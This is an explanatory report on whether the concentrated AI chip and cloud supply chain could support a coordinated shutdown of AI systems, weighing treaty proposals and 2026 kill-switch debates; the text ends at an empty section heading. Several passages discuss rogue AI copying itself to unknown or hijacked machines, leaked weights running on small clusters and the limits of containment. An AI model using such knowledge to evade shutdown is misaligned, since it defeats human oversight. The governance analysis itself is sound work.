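# Chip and cloud market concentration as an aid to a coordinated AI shutdown

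## What AI runs on and what cutting it off would mean

A coordinated AI shutdown is a proposed emergency measure in which firms and governments jointly cut off an AI system, or a whole class of them, from the hardware it needs to run. AI models run on specialised chips in buildings that people own, power and repair. The chips wear out, and replacing them requires a long industrial process. In principle, this dependence on hardware lets people control an AI system without understanding its software.

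Writers on AI risk disagree about how much protection AI's dependence on humans provides. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a tai which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI), argues that an AI which destroyed humanity would also destroy its own means of survival, because human staff run the power grid, AI chips last about five to seven years, and each step in making their replacements has only a few key players. The dependence may be temporary. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could maintain and expand its own factories, mines and power plants with no human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

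Sceptics answer that too many parties would have to agree. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a meeting at the British Foreign Office, raises the question of who "we" would be, since people whose livelihoods depend on a system have reason to resist its removal and those who want it gone face a collective action problem. *Can we just pull the plug?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, adds that companies are reluctant to turn off systems that earn them revenue.

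One argument is that most of the world would not have to agree to a shutdown, because a few parties could decide the outcome. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the supply chain for AI chips as extremely concentrated. In this report, the "cut-off coalition" means the firms and governments that would have to act together to withhold chips, servicing or computing power. Its minimum size depends on who does what in the supply chain and on what its members are trying to stop.

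### One chip from lithography machine to data centre

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculation, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit), a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Nvidia designs its accelerators, and other companies manufacture them. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy economies, describes the supply chain as having multiple layers, often with only a few suppliers at each. A layer is one stage of supply: lithography, fabrication, memory, packaging, accelerator design or cloud.

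The Dutch company ASML builds the machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns onto silicon. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and Sastry and colleagues name ASML as its only manufacturer. They note that some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, but with a significant loss of efficiency. Chip factories, or fabs, need ASML for the machines and then for years of parts and servicing.

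TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, owns such machines. A foundry makes chips that other firms design. TSMC takes Nvidia's design and prints many copies of it on a silicon disc called a wafer, working in clean rooms because a speck of dust can destroy a chip. Each finished wafer yields multiple logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces this part of the chain. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and Google's seventh-generation TPUs compete for customers, but TSMC makes both with the same manufacturing process.

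Three other companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make the memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of ordinary memory dies that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. It takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard memory, so makers that expand HBM output give up a good deal of their other business.

Packaging fixes logic dies and memory stacks onto a shared base. TSMC does most of this too, using a technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) that CNAS finds in nearly every major AI chip. A shortage of logic dies, memory stacks or packaging capacity holds up the finished accelerator. Limited CoWoS capacity reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million. A refusal to supply would reduce output in the same way. A choke point is a layer of the supply chain where one or a few firms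 can stop everything that depends on it. It stops being a choke point if buyers can find a second source, meaning another supplier able to replace one that refuses.

After testing, the accelerator goes to a server manufacturer such as Foxconn or Quanta, which mounts it on a board with ordinary processors and networking chips and fits the boards into racks. The racks go to a data centre, where the operator provides electricity, cooling and network connections. The largest owners are the hyperscalers, which in the main US count are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Newer and smaller firms that rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. An AI developer either owns its chips or rents time on someone else's.

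Control over a chip passes to the data centre operator on delivery. Sastry and colleagues explain that whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it, most crudely by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. ASML and TSMC have no comparable control over a chip once it has left the factory.

Some accelerators are made outside this supply chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, says the chain is narrow enough to monitor but acknowledges that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

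### Installed chips, new chips and what they do

The stock of AI computing is the chips already installed, and the flow is the new chips made and delivered each period. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus deliveries, minus the chips that owners retired. A manufacturer that refuses to supply chips affects only deliveries.

CNAS estimates that production of AI computing power grows more than threefold a year. If output had tripled every year for several years, about two thirds of all installed computing power would be less than a year old (1 ÷ (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 2/3). A halt in production would leave this mostly new stock in place, three times as much as a halt one year earlier would have left.

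Chipmaking machines, like chips, remain usable after sales stop. If ASML stopped selling them, TSMC would go on printing wafers with the machines it already owns, and the effects would come later, first as lost growth and then as breakdowns. Chips typically last a few years, but a factory can produce them for many, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposed treaty, recommends stricter limits on manufacturing equipment than on chips.

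AI uses chips for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model. Training produces the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, and anyone who has the file can copy it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), one of the most capable models may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single copy of it can run on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the leading openly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a hard drive.

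Inference for all users still costs many times as much as training, according to Sastry and colleagues. But that total covers serving the public, and a dangerous system might need far fewer copies. The computing power owned by parties outside the cut-off coalition could therefore be too little to train a leading model but enough to run an existing one.

### What a shutdown would stop

"Shutdown" can mean at least three things: stopping one named system, switching off all of the most capable systems for a time, or preventing anyone from building new ones. These aims involve different layers of the AI supply chain, and a coalition large enough to achieve one may be useless for another.

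Stopping one named system is mainly a job for its developer and the cloud firms that host it. Chipmakers have little role because the system already has its chips. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* considers GPT-4, now an old OpenAI model. If staff had found it preparing to copy itself across the internet, they would have had to turn off ChatGPT and several interfaces through which other companies' software reached the model, in multiple data centres. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) also finds that today's strongest systems, which run across many machines, cannot be switched off at a single point. This makes a shutdown awkward, but the operator can manage it if it knows where everything is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that operators can disconnect a model on known infrastructure, but notes that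 this plan assumes people notice the danger in time, can reach the machines involved, and do not create a greater hazard by interrupting the model.

A rogue AI is harder to shut down if copies of it are running in unknown places. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe an optimistic case in which the AI has spread to a limited number of data centres that the authorities can easily find and shut off. In their pessimistic case, many copies run on home computers or a network of hijacked machines. For this case they suggest only research into measures such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and they are unsure that anything would work. A coalition of chip and cloud firms could do little to help in the pessimistic case.

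Temporarily switching off all of the most capable AI systems would involve every owner of a data centre that can run them, in every country. Shutting them down is physically simple. An operator can cut the whole building's main and backup power, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that outsiders could check this from the site's power draw and perhaps by thermal imaging. Cutting the power also stops any other important computing in the building. Alternatively, the operator can unplug only the AI chips, and inspectors can confirm this with cameras or a visit.

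Chip designers would gain a role in switching off installed chips if accelerators needed permission to run. In 2024 CNAS proposed chips that stop working without a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against tampering, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in all cutting-edge AI chips. Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre-level controls as technologically ready and on-chip controls as far from ready. For now, switching off installed chips is up to data-centre owners and the governments that can give them orders.

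The manufacturing layers matter most for the remaining aim, which is to prevent anyone from building new systems. One way to do this is to restrict training in data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" for training runs above an agreed size, and Barnett considers limits on training much easier to enforce than limits on inference, because training currently needs so many chips working together. The other way is to stop making the chips. Barnett and colleagues outline a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which a few dozen advanced fabs produce, and propose that rival states use satellite imagery and electricity monitoring to confirm that the fabs have closed. Under the proposed treaty, the layers to monitor would be HBM production, logic fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly, and key inputs such as EUV machines.

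Barnett, Scher and Abecassis seem optimistic in thinking that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without control over existing chips. They say that its effect depends on how soon it begins, and the installed chips could go on training models throughout. Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low end, it would fall ninefold in two years, so a fixed stock of chips could train steadily more capable models unless governments also restricted the research.

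### Counting chips and measuring concentration

Analysts who compare fleets of different chips often convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia accelerator from the early 2020s. They divide each chip's rated speed, in arithmetic operations per second, by the H100's. A thousand chips rated at half the H100's speed count as 500 H100-equivalents. Rated speed varies with the numerical precision of the calculation, so both speeds have to be measured at the same precision.

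The unit measures a chip's rated speed, not how much useful work it does. Sastry and colleagues list memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the speed of communication between chips as further measures of quality, and CNAS stresses that a running model's performance depends on how quickly the chip can move data through its memory. Two chips with the same rated speed count equally, even if one has half the memory bandwidth and so does about half the work on a task limited by that bandwidth. A chip kept in a warehouse because there is no electricity to run it also counts in full.

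For the concentration of a layer there are two common measures. The combined share of the largest n firms is the sum of their market shares. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use when they assess mergers, is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. It runs from near zero, for a market of very many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Here are two invented markets with four firms each:

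| | Shares of the four firms | Largest firm | Largest two | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 50% | 80% | 2,500 + 900 + 225 + 25 = 3,650 |
| Market B | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 70% | 80% | 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 5,200 |

The two-firm share is 80% in both markets, so a coalition of the two largest firms would leave 20% of supply outside. The HHI differs between them because squaring the shares gives extra weight to the largest firm. In Market B one firm's refusal removes 70% of supply, while in Market A losing that much would take at least two refusals. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, about 2.7 for Market A and 1.9 for Market B.

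Neither measure accounts for spare capacity. The leader's refusal in Market B would remove the full 70% of supply if the small firms' factories were already full, but the loss would soon shrink well below that if they could quickly double their output. The measures also depend on whether the shares are of this year's chip sales, which are a flow, or of installed computing, which is a stock. Some companies also appear in more than one layer. TSMC both fabricates and packages chips, and Google designs accelerators and owns data centres, so adding up the leading firms layer by layer overstates the number of parties that would have to agree.

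## The case that a few firms could cut AI off

A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power to build an AI model. The argument for a small cut-off coalition begins with the claim that computing power is the easiest of these for outsiders to find, count and withhold. Sastry and colleagues argued in February 2024 that governments can steer AI through its hardware because computing power has these three properties and few firms supply it.

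The concentration of chip and cloud firms matters to a shutdown only if AI depends on large amounts of hardware, and the figures suggest that it does. The computing used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. The amount of computing that chips provided for the same money doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and building larger clusters of chips that work together. A developer without access to new chips would soon fall behind this trend.

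### Four properties of computing power

Large amounts of computing power are detectable because they need so much electricity and space. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business had announced. Nvidia's eight-chip system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 systems in such a cluster would draw about 25 megawatts, excluding storage, networking and cooling. The data centres that house these clusters can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and their owners need permits and a power supply. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. An owner could still hide chips underground or inside another industrial site. Outsiders who found a data centre would also need its owner to tell them which models run there. Data, algorithms and weights are harder to detect because they are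 files that can be stored on ordinary computers.

Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. It is also rivalrous, meaning that a chip busy with one customer's calculation cannot do another's at the same time. Hackers can break in and use someone's chips, but the owner can throw them out after noticing. Published data and algorithms have neither property. Anyone who has downloaded a research paper can share copies with almost no effort or expense, even after the original website takes it down. Released or stolen model weights can be shared the same way. Copyright, contracts and criminal law give only partial protection, especially across borders. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

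Inspectors can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and bandwidth. An agreement can therefore set a numerical limit, and the parties can check whether anyone has exceeded it. Researchers' skill is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and differ between fields.

Sastry and colleagues summarise the comparison in a set of ratings, which are their own judgements and not measurements:

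| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Trained models rate high on concentration, presumably because only tens of organisations develop leading models, but they rate low on detectability and quantifiability. The ratings therefore support acting before a model is trained, while its developer still needs a large cluster.

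The evidence for concentrated supply comes from market shares in the early 2020s. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the foundry market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. (Smaller numbers denote more advanced generations of chipmaking technology.) Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared percentage shares) of 8,200, equivalent to about 1.2 equal-sized firms, though they leave out companies that make chips only for themselves. Across all generations of chips the two firms together had 74.3%, so supply was more concentrated for advanced chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled most of the data centres outside China that could train large models. A coalition forming now would need current figures.

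Sastry and colleagues doubt that rivals could quickly replace a missing supplier, because new firms face high barriers to entry and the industry is slow to raise output.

### Layers in series, firms in parallel

An accelerator needs lithography, fabrication, memory and packaging, so a coalition can stop production of new accelerators by blocking any one of these layers of the supply chain. Every firm in that layer has to refuse to supply, because a buyer that one memory maker turns away can go to another. The coalition can therefore choose the layer with the fewest firms, and it does not need the leading firms in the others.

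The smallest coalition that could stop the production of new chips consists of every firm in the supply-chain layer with the fewest firms. With one maker of EUV machines, two advanced foundries (as in 2020) and three makers of high-bandwidth memory, that coalition is ASML alone. TSMC and Samsung could also stop production together, and so could the three memory companies. A fourth memory maker would not make the smallest coalition any larger as long as ASML had no competitor. A country that wanted to be safe from a cut-off would need a second source at every narrow layer.

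A coalition has more options if it can accept a partial shutdown. Based on 2020 market shares, if TSMC alone had refused to supply chips, about 90% of advanced foundry output would have been lost until Samsung could expand.

The series arrangement also gives organisers more than one chance to succeed. Suppose six separate firms fill three layers of one, two and three firms, and each firm has a 50% chance of refusing to supply. The chances that every firm in a layer refuses are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the chance that at least one layer refuses completely is 1 − (1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8), or about 67%. A single layer of five firms would have only a 3% chance of refusing completely. This calculation assumes the firms decide independently, which real firms would not. One government order might reach several at once, or each might wait for the others to move.

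This minimum number of firms holds only if every chip passes through the chosen layer. If there were a complete second supply chain, the coalition would have to cut both. If the two chains shared no layer, the coalition would need enough firms to stop each one separately. For example, if one firm could stop the first chain and two could stop the second, the coalition would need all three. China's domestic chipmaking is the obvious candidate for a second chain.

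The smallest coalition is also not necessarily the fastest. TSMC and Samsung together could halt new chips much sooner than ASML could alone, because foundries already own EUV machines.

### Why small numbers help

Firms that act together need to know what the others will do. If every pair of firms needs its own understanding, n firms need n(n−1)/2 of them, so five firms need 10 and 50 firms need 1,225. The difference is smaller if one government or treaty body deals with each firm separately, because five firms then need five understandings and 50 firms need 50.

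In *collective action*, the economist Mancur Olson (2008) gives two conditions that can make joint action possible, one of which is that the group is small enough. In an industry with two large firms, each firm's lobbying noticeably affects the other's profits, so both have a reason to bargain. The incentive to act weakens as a group grows, because each of ten identical members receives a tenth of the benefit of acting, while each of a million receives a millionth.

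A shutdown fits this model only in part. Olson's two firms share the whole benefit of their lobbying, whereas protection from a dangerous AI would go to everyone and the lost sales would fall on the firms that refused to supply. He also expects small groups to succeed when they have time to bargain, and an emergency might not leave that time. Having few firms makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but it does not give a chip company a reason to want one. Olson's other condition, "selective incentives", could provide that reason. These are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member does its share. Governments can impose them, and governments are the main actors in the more detailed plans for restraining AI.

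### Restraining AI through a narrow supply chain

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett says governments would have to ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather all AI clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, and check what the chips there were doing. They would also have to track the production of new chips so that only monitored data centres received them, and restrict research that could undermine the limits, such as ways to spread one training run over many small clusters. Rival states would have to verify one another's compliance.

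The plan builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Barnett wrote with Aaron Scher and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands if they admitted inspectors.

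Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A secret run on a permitted cluster would be possible but slow. The authors expect a limit this low to be hard to enforce. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

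New chips would be easier to control. Inspectors would follow them from fabrication to a declared facility, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. According to the draft treaty, there would be very few plants to watch. Most AI chips in late 2025 were made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which the draft estimates only two or three plants could run.

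Few parties would make decisions under the proposed agreement. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and decisions would require both to agree, so either could block them. TSMC is in Taiwan, whose disputed status complicates any treaty with China. One suggestion is that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party to it.

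Other countries would have a practical reason to join. Members could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. This is a selective incentive in Olson's sense. It depends on concentrated supply, which would leave a country that stayed out with few other places to buy.

Concentration would also help if a country left the agreement and tried to build superintelligence before others could stop it. The draft treaty would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production so that no country could build up a large surplus before leaving. The authors considered a harsher version in which countries would decommission their existing chips and the chip supply chain, and they estimate that a defector might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They chose to keep the chips running because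 they think monitoring can work and the existing uses of AI are valuable, but they admit that this leaves less time to respond.

Barnett calls the concentration of chipmaking a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it. He recommends export controls that would, at a minimum, restrict chipmaking equipment to countries likely to accept future inspections. To keep installed chips concentrated, he would limit direct sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead. He expects these measures to cost relatively little today, and thinks a government that lost track of new chip production would find it hard to regain control.

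A way of making AI chips without giant factories would remove this advantage. Barnett thinks that is unlikely soon, since new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. A more immediate weakness is that his plan depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips staying small. Even if governments monitored 95% of a fast-growing stock, the other 5% could grow large enough for a secret training run.

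### What each proposal would stop

Sastry and colleagues do not propose a shutdown, and they disagree about which, if any, of the measures they describe would be desirable. They argue that rules for finished models are not enough, because a single copy needs so little computing power that it is hard to locate, so they focus mainly on overseeing development. They do say that if investigators could trace harmful output to a particular model, regulators could work with the cloud provider to shut it down immediately, much as authorities shut down servers that host illegal drug sales. One regulator and one cloud firm might be enough if the model ran only on that firm's machines.

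Barnett wants to prevent the training of new, dangerous models. He would let people keep using existing models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous, but he thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would be far harder to contain once someone had trained it. The draft treaty would also let existing versions of services such as ChatGPT continue. It aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would require a data centre's operator to power down its AI hardware if inspectors could not establish that the centre was obeying the rules, and inspectors would keep checking that the hardware stayed off.

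Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, have a broader target. They want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI on demand. They hope it will lead to a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems. A Halt would cover systems that people already use, so chipmakers could not bring it about alone. Barnett is an author of this paper, the treaty and *The Closing Window*, so the three are not independent support for the same idea.

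## The case that few suppliers do not make a shutdown possible

A sceptic can accept that a handful of firms make and house most AI chips and still doubt that they could shut AI down. The optimistic case rests on three assumptions: that control over new chips gives control over AI that is already running, that a coalition with most of the world's computing power has enough for a shutdown to work, and that a small group will be willing to take part. The sceptical case is that all three are wrong. Its most careful parts come from Barnett, and much of the rest comes from politicians, officials and technology executives who argued in 2026 over whether governments should have an AI "kill switch".

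### New chips and running chips

Installed chips keep working when deliveries stop, and Barnett considers them much harder to track than new production. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and governments may refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres. A state that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Long public negotiations over cutting off supply could therefore enlarge the stock the coalition would later have to deal with.

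Optimists can answer that this only changes who has to join. Barnett notes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, so a coalition that included their owners could still be small.

### How large a share is enough

If the cut-off coalition owns a share c of the total stock of computing power, S, then parties outside it own the remainder, (1 − c) × S. The coalition can be certain of preventing a particular job only if the remainder is less than m, the smallest amount of computing power that can do the job. Its share must therefore exceed 1 − m/S.

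Barnett's rough figures for m are 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a leading model and "only a few" to run it. With ten GPUs standing for "a few" and two invented sizes for the world's stock, the coalition would need more than these shares:

| Job to prevent | Stock of 10 million GPUs | Stock of 30 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Training with 100,000 GPUs | 99% | 99.67% |
| Training with 10,000 GPUs | 99.9% | 99.97% |
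| Running one copy on 10 GPUs | 99.9999% | 99.99997% |

These thresholds are probably too strict for training, which currently needs many chips working closely together. The chips outside a coalition's control would be scattered among many owners. But running a copy needs only ten chips in one place, so no realistic coalition could own enough hardware to prevent it.

The table also assumes that someone outside the coalition has the model's weights. If the developer holds the only copies, it can stop the system by itself, however small its share of the world's chips. Containing a trained model therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can keep track of its copies.

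### Preventing a model and containing one

Barnett doubts that anyone can carry out a coordinated AI shutdown. Developers train a leading model on many chips at once, keep many instances of its weights on different hardware, and save many intermediate versions. Dozens or thousands of copies may exist before anyone releases or steals the model.

A developer could delete every copy of a model's weights and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Tamper-proof logs of the training run would not be enough, because someone might have extracted the weights through a side-channel attack, which infers data from physical traces such as a chip's power use. That could be the developer itself, which has the best access to the hardware. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. After the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, he would want, at a minimum, monitoring of what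 the developer runs and surveillance for attempts to move the weights elsewhere, though even that might come too late.

Barnett thinks that if the weights got out, a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small for governments to monitor. If only a limited group had the weights, the authorities might stop them spreading further, but would struggle to confirm that they had succeeded. He is especially worried about models that can do AI research, because running one could produce rapid improvements without another large training run.

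Proof of deletion matters more for some shutdowns than for others. If two rival states agree to destroy a model, each needs to know that the other has not kept a copy, so the agreement could fail if they cannot verify deletion. But a government trying to stop a system that is attacking hospitals would gain a great deal from switching off every copy it knew about, even if it suspected that others existed.

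A partial cut-off would also reduce the number of copies of the system that could run. In the table's smaller world, all the chips together could run a million copies at ten GPUs each. If a coalition with 99% of the chips shut them down, the rest could run at most 10,000. That would slow any activity that depends on volume, such as attacking many companies at once, and give defenders time to repair their systems. It would help much less if one copy could do the damage alone, for instance by helping someone design a biological weapon. Barnett allows for an intermediate case. Some models become more capable when they run for longer, and if reaching a dangerous level that way takes a lot of computing, it may be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

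Barnett can doubt that containment would work and still want chipmaking to stay concentrated, because he would use the narrow supply chain to prevent the training in the first place. An optimist thinking of a ban on large training runs and a sceptic thinking of escaped copies can therefore both agree with everything he writes.

### A small group and a willing one

When there are few suppliers, each one is harder to replace. If a coalition needs three cloud firms and one declines, there may be no fourth that can take its place.

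Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, told a parliamentary debate on 2 June 2026 that Britain had no "big red button" for a dangerous data centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He proposed adding new clause 12 to a cybersecurity bill. The clause, as set out in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system there. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure posing a catastrophic risk, and would have to report to Parliament within seven days. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled an amendment with a similar aim in the House of Lords.

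The UK government rejected a call for an AI kill switch. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly said in TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that a domestic switch would do little to protect a country from superintelligent systems built in the United States. Each government can cite the countries that have not joined a coalition as its reason for staying out, and if all of them do so, no coalition forms.

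Supporters had a narrower purpose in mind. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI and backed Sobel's amendment, said in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* that the power would help when someone used British data centres for cyber attacks or built superintelligence in Britain. Kokotajlo told reporters that having switches is better than not having them, but that politicians should concentrate on diplomacy with the United States, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026).

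The US government has shown that it will act against a single firm. In June 2026 it ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to two of its newest models, Mythos and Fable, for all foreign nationals. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. One government and one developer were enough to withdraw the two models, without shutting down a cloud service. But Anthropic knew where its models were running and complied, and the government was mainly worried about foreigners misusing them, so the episode is weak evidence about whether Washington would halt all of America's strongest systems while China halted its own.

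Barnett also lists political obstacles, including public dependence on AI, lobbying by AI companies and the reluctance of major powers to admit inspectors. He thinks the lobbying and the reluctance are reversible, but that the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. He considers world leaders unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted them at nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

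### Practical objections to a kill switch

Many critics of the 2026 proposals objected that AI runs in too many places. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson, head of enterprise at the security company Check Point, says that AI is on phones and laptops and across networks as well as in data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. The Indian Express (2026) attributes a similar objection about data centres around the world to unnamed experts. Wilson's point holds for AI in general, but it is less of an obstacle to shutting down the largest models, because an ordinary phone or laptop does not have the memory to run a model with a terabyte of weights. Mondaq's commentary says that nearly all AI systems currently run in third-party data centres, where disconnecting users or closing the site would work. It adds that switches on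 local devices are harder to build and easier to defeat.

The Indian Express also mentions the backup systems that preserve a data centre's work during an outage. Engineers build these for accidents, and an owner who wants to stop a system can switch off the backups too. Backups would cause more trouble if a shutdown order reached only some sites, because software might then move the work to those still running. Concentrated ownership helps with this problem because a cloud firm can give one order to all its data centres.

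A third problem, which concentration makes worse, is that essential services run on the same hardware as AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market, citing the competition regulator. The tax authority and the National Health Service have multi-year agreements with them. She was arguing against dependence on foreign suppliers and complained that the government does not track how far it relies on the two firms. A coalition of two companies is easy to assemble, but a shutdown that switched off both of their clouds could disable tax collection and hospitals.

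Gary Barlet, public sector chief technology officer at the security firm Illumio, told ITPro that companies have built AI into so many of their operations that losing a model overnight could cause economic harm. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot goes further in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. He writes that large organisations run thousands of models and connected services, and that shutting them all down to stop one misbehaving agent (an AI program that takes actions by itself) would do more damage than the agent. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who supported new clause 12, said its cost would be "minimal", according to the official record, Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026), but she was talking about installing the switches, and using one on a whole data centre could cost far more.

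The obvious reply is to make the shutdown narrower. New clause 12 would let the minister stop one AI system and leave the rest of the data centre running. The ThoughtSpot executive recommends that companies do something similar by revoking an agent's passwords, access keys and database permissions while everything else continues. A cloud firm could suspend one named customer at a small fraction of the cost of closing its cloud. This works if the provider can tell which account the system is using. A system that had spread across many stolen accounts would be harder to isolate, and the provider might have to choose between missing some copies and cutting off innocent customers.

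Many organisations are not ready to shut down even a single AI agent. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Stopping an agent may also leave its earlier actions in progress. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes a hypothetical agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, which may carry it out after the agent has stopped. The article cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the link between an agent and the machines running its model.

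A coordinated shutdown depends on somebody noticing the problem. Critics cited by Arab48 say that some attacks by AI agents took months to discover, by which time the break-ins were largely over. This objection seems stronger than the one about backups, because a coalition of any size can act only on what it knows. It is a reason to improve monitoring as well as to doubt the kill switch. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, says in ITPro's article that a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself but would set a minimum emergency standard for developers.

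### Five disputed questions

Once the two sides specify which shutdown they mean, their disagreement comes down largely to five questions of fact:

1. **How concentrated is each layer?** Optimists need at least one layer where a few firms can stop everything that depends on it and buyers have no second source.
2. **How soon would a refusal take effect?** A cut-off that takes years may stop future models, but it cannot end an emergency this week.
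3. **What could the remainder run?** It might support a new training run, many copies of an existing model, or only a few copies too slow to do much harm.
4. **How quickly are alternative suppliers growing?** A coalition large enough today may be too small by the time anyone needs it.
5. **Would the firms and governments act?** They would have to accept the losses, trust one another to do the same, and decide before the damage was done.

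## The case for spreading supply more widely

Barnett wants governments to keep chipmaking concentrated in case they need to restrain AI. Many economists, officials and companies want it spread more widely, mostly because they worry about high prices, dependence on foreign suppliers, fragile supply chains or private power, not because of a shutdown. But their remedies would change who has to join a coalition to cut off supply.

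### What competition authorities object to

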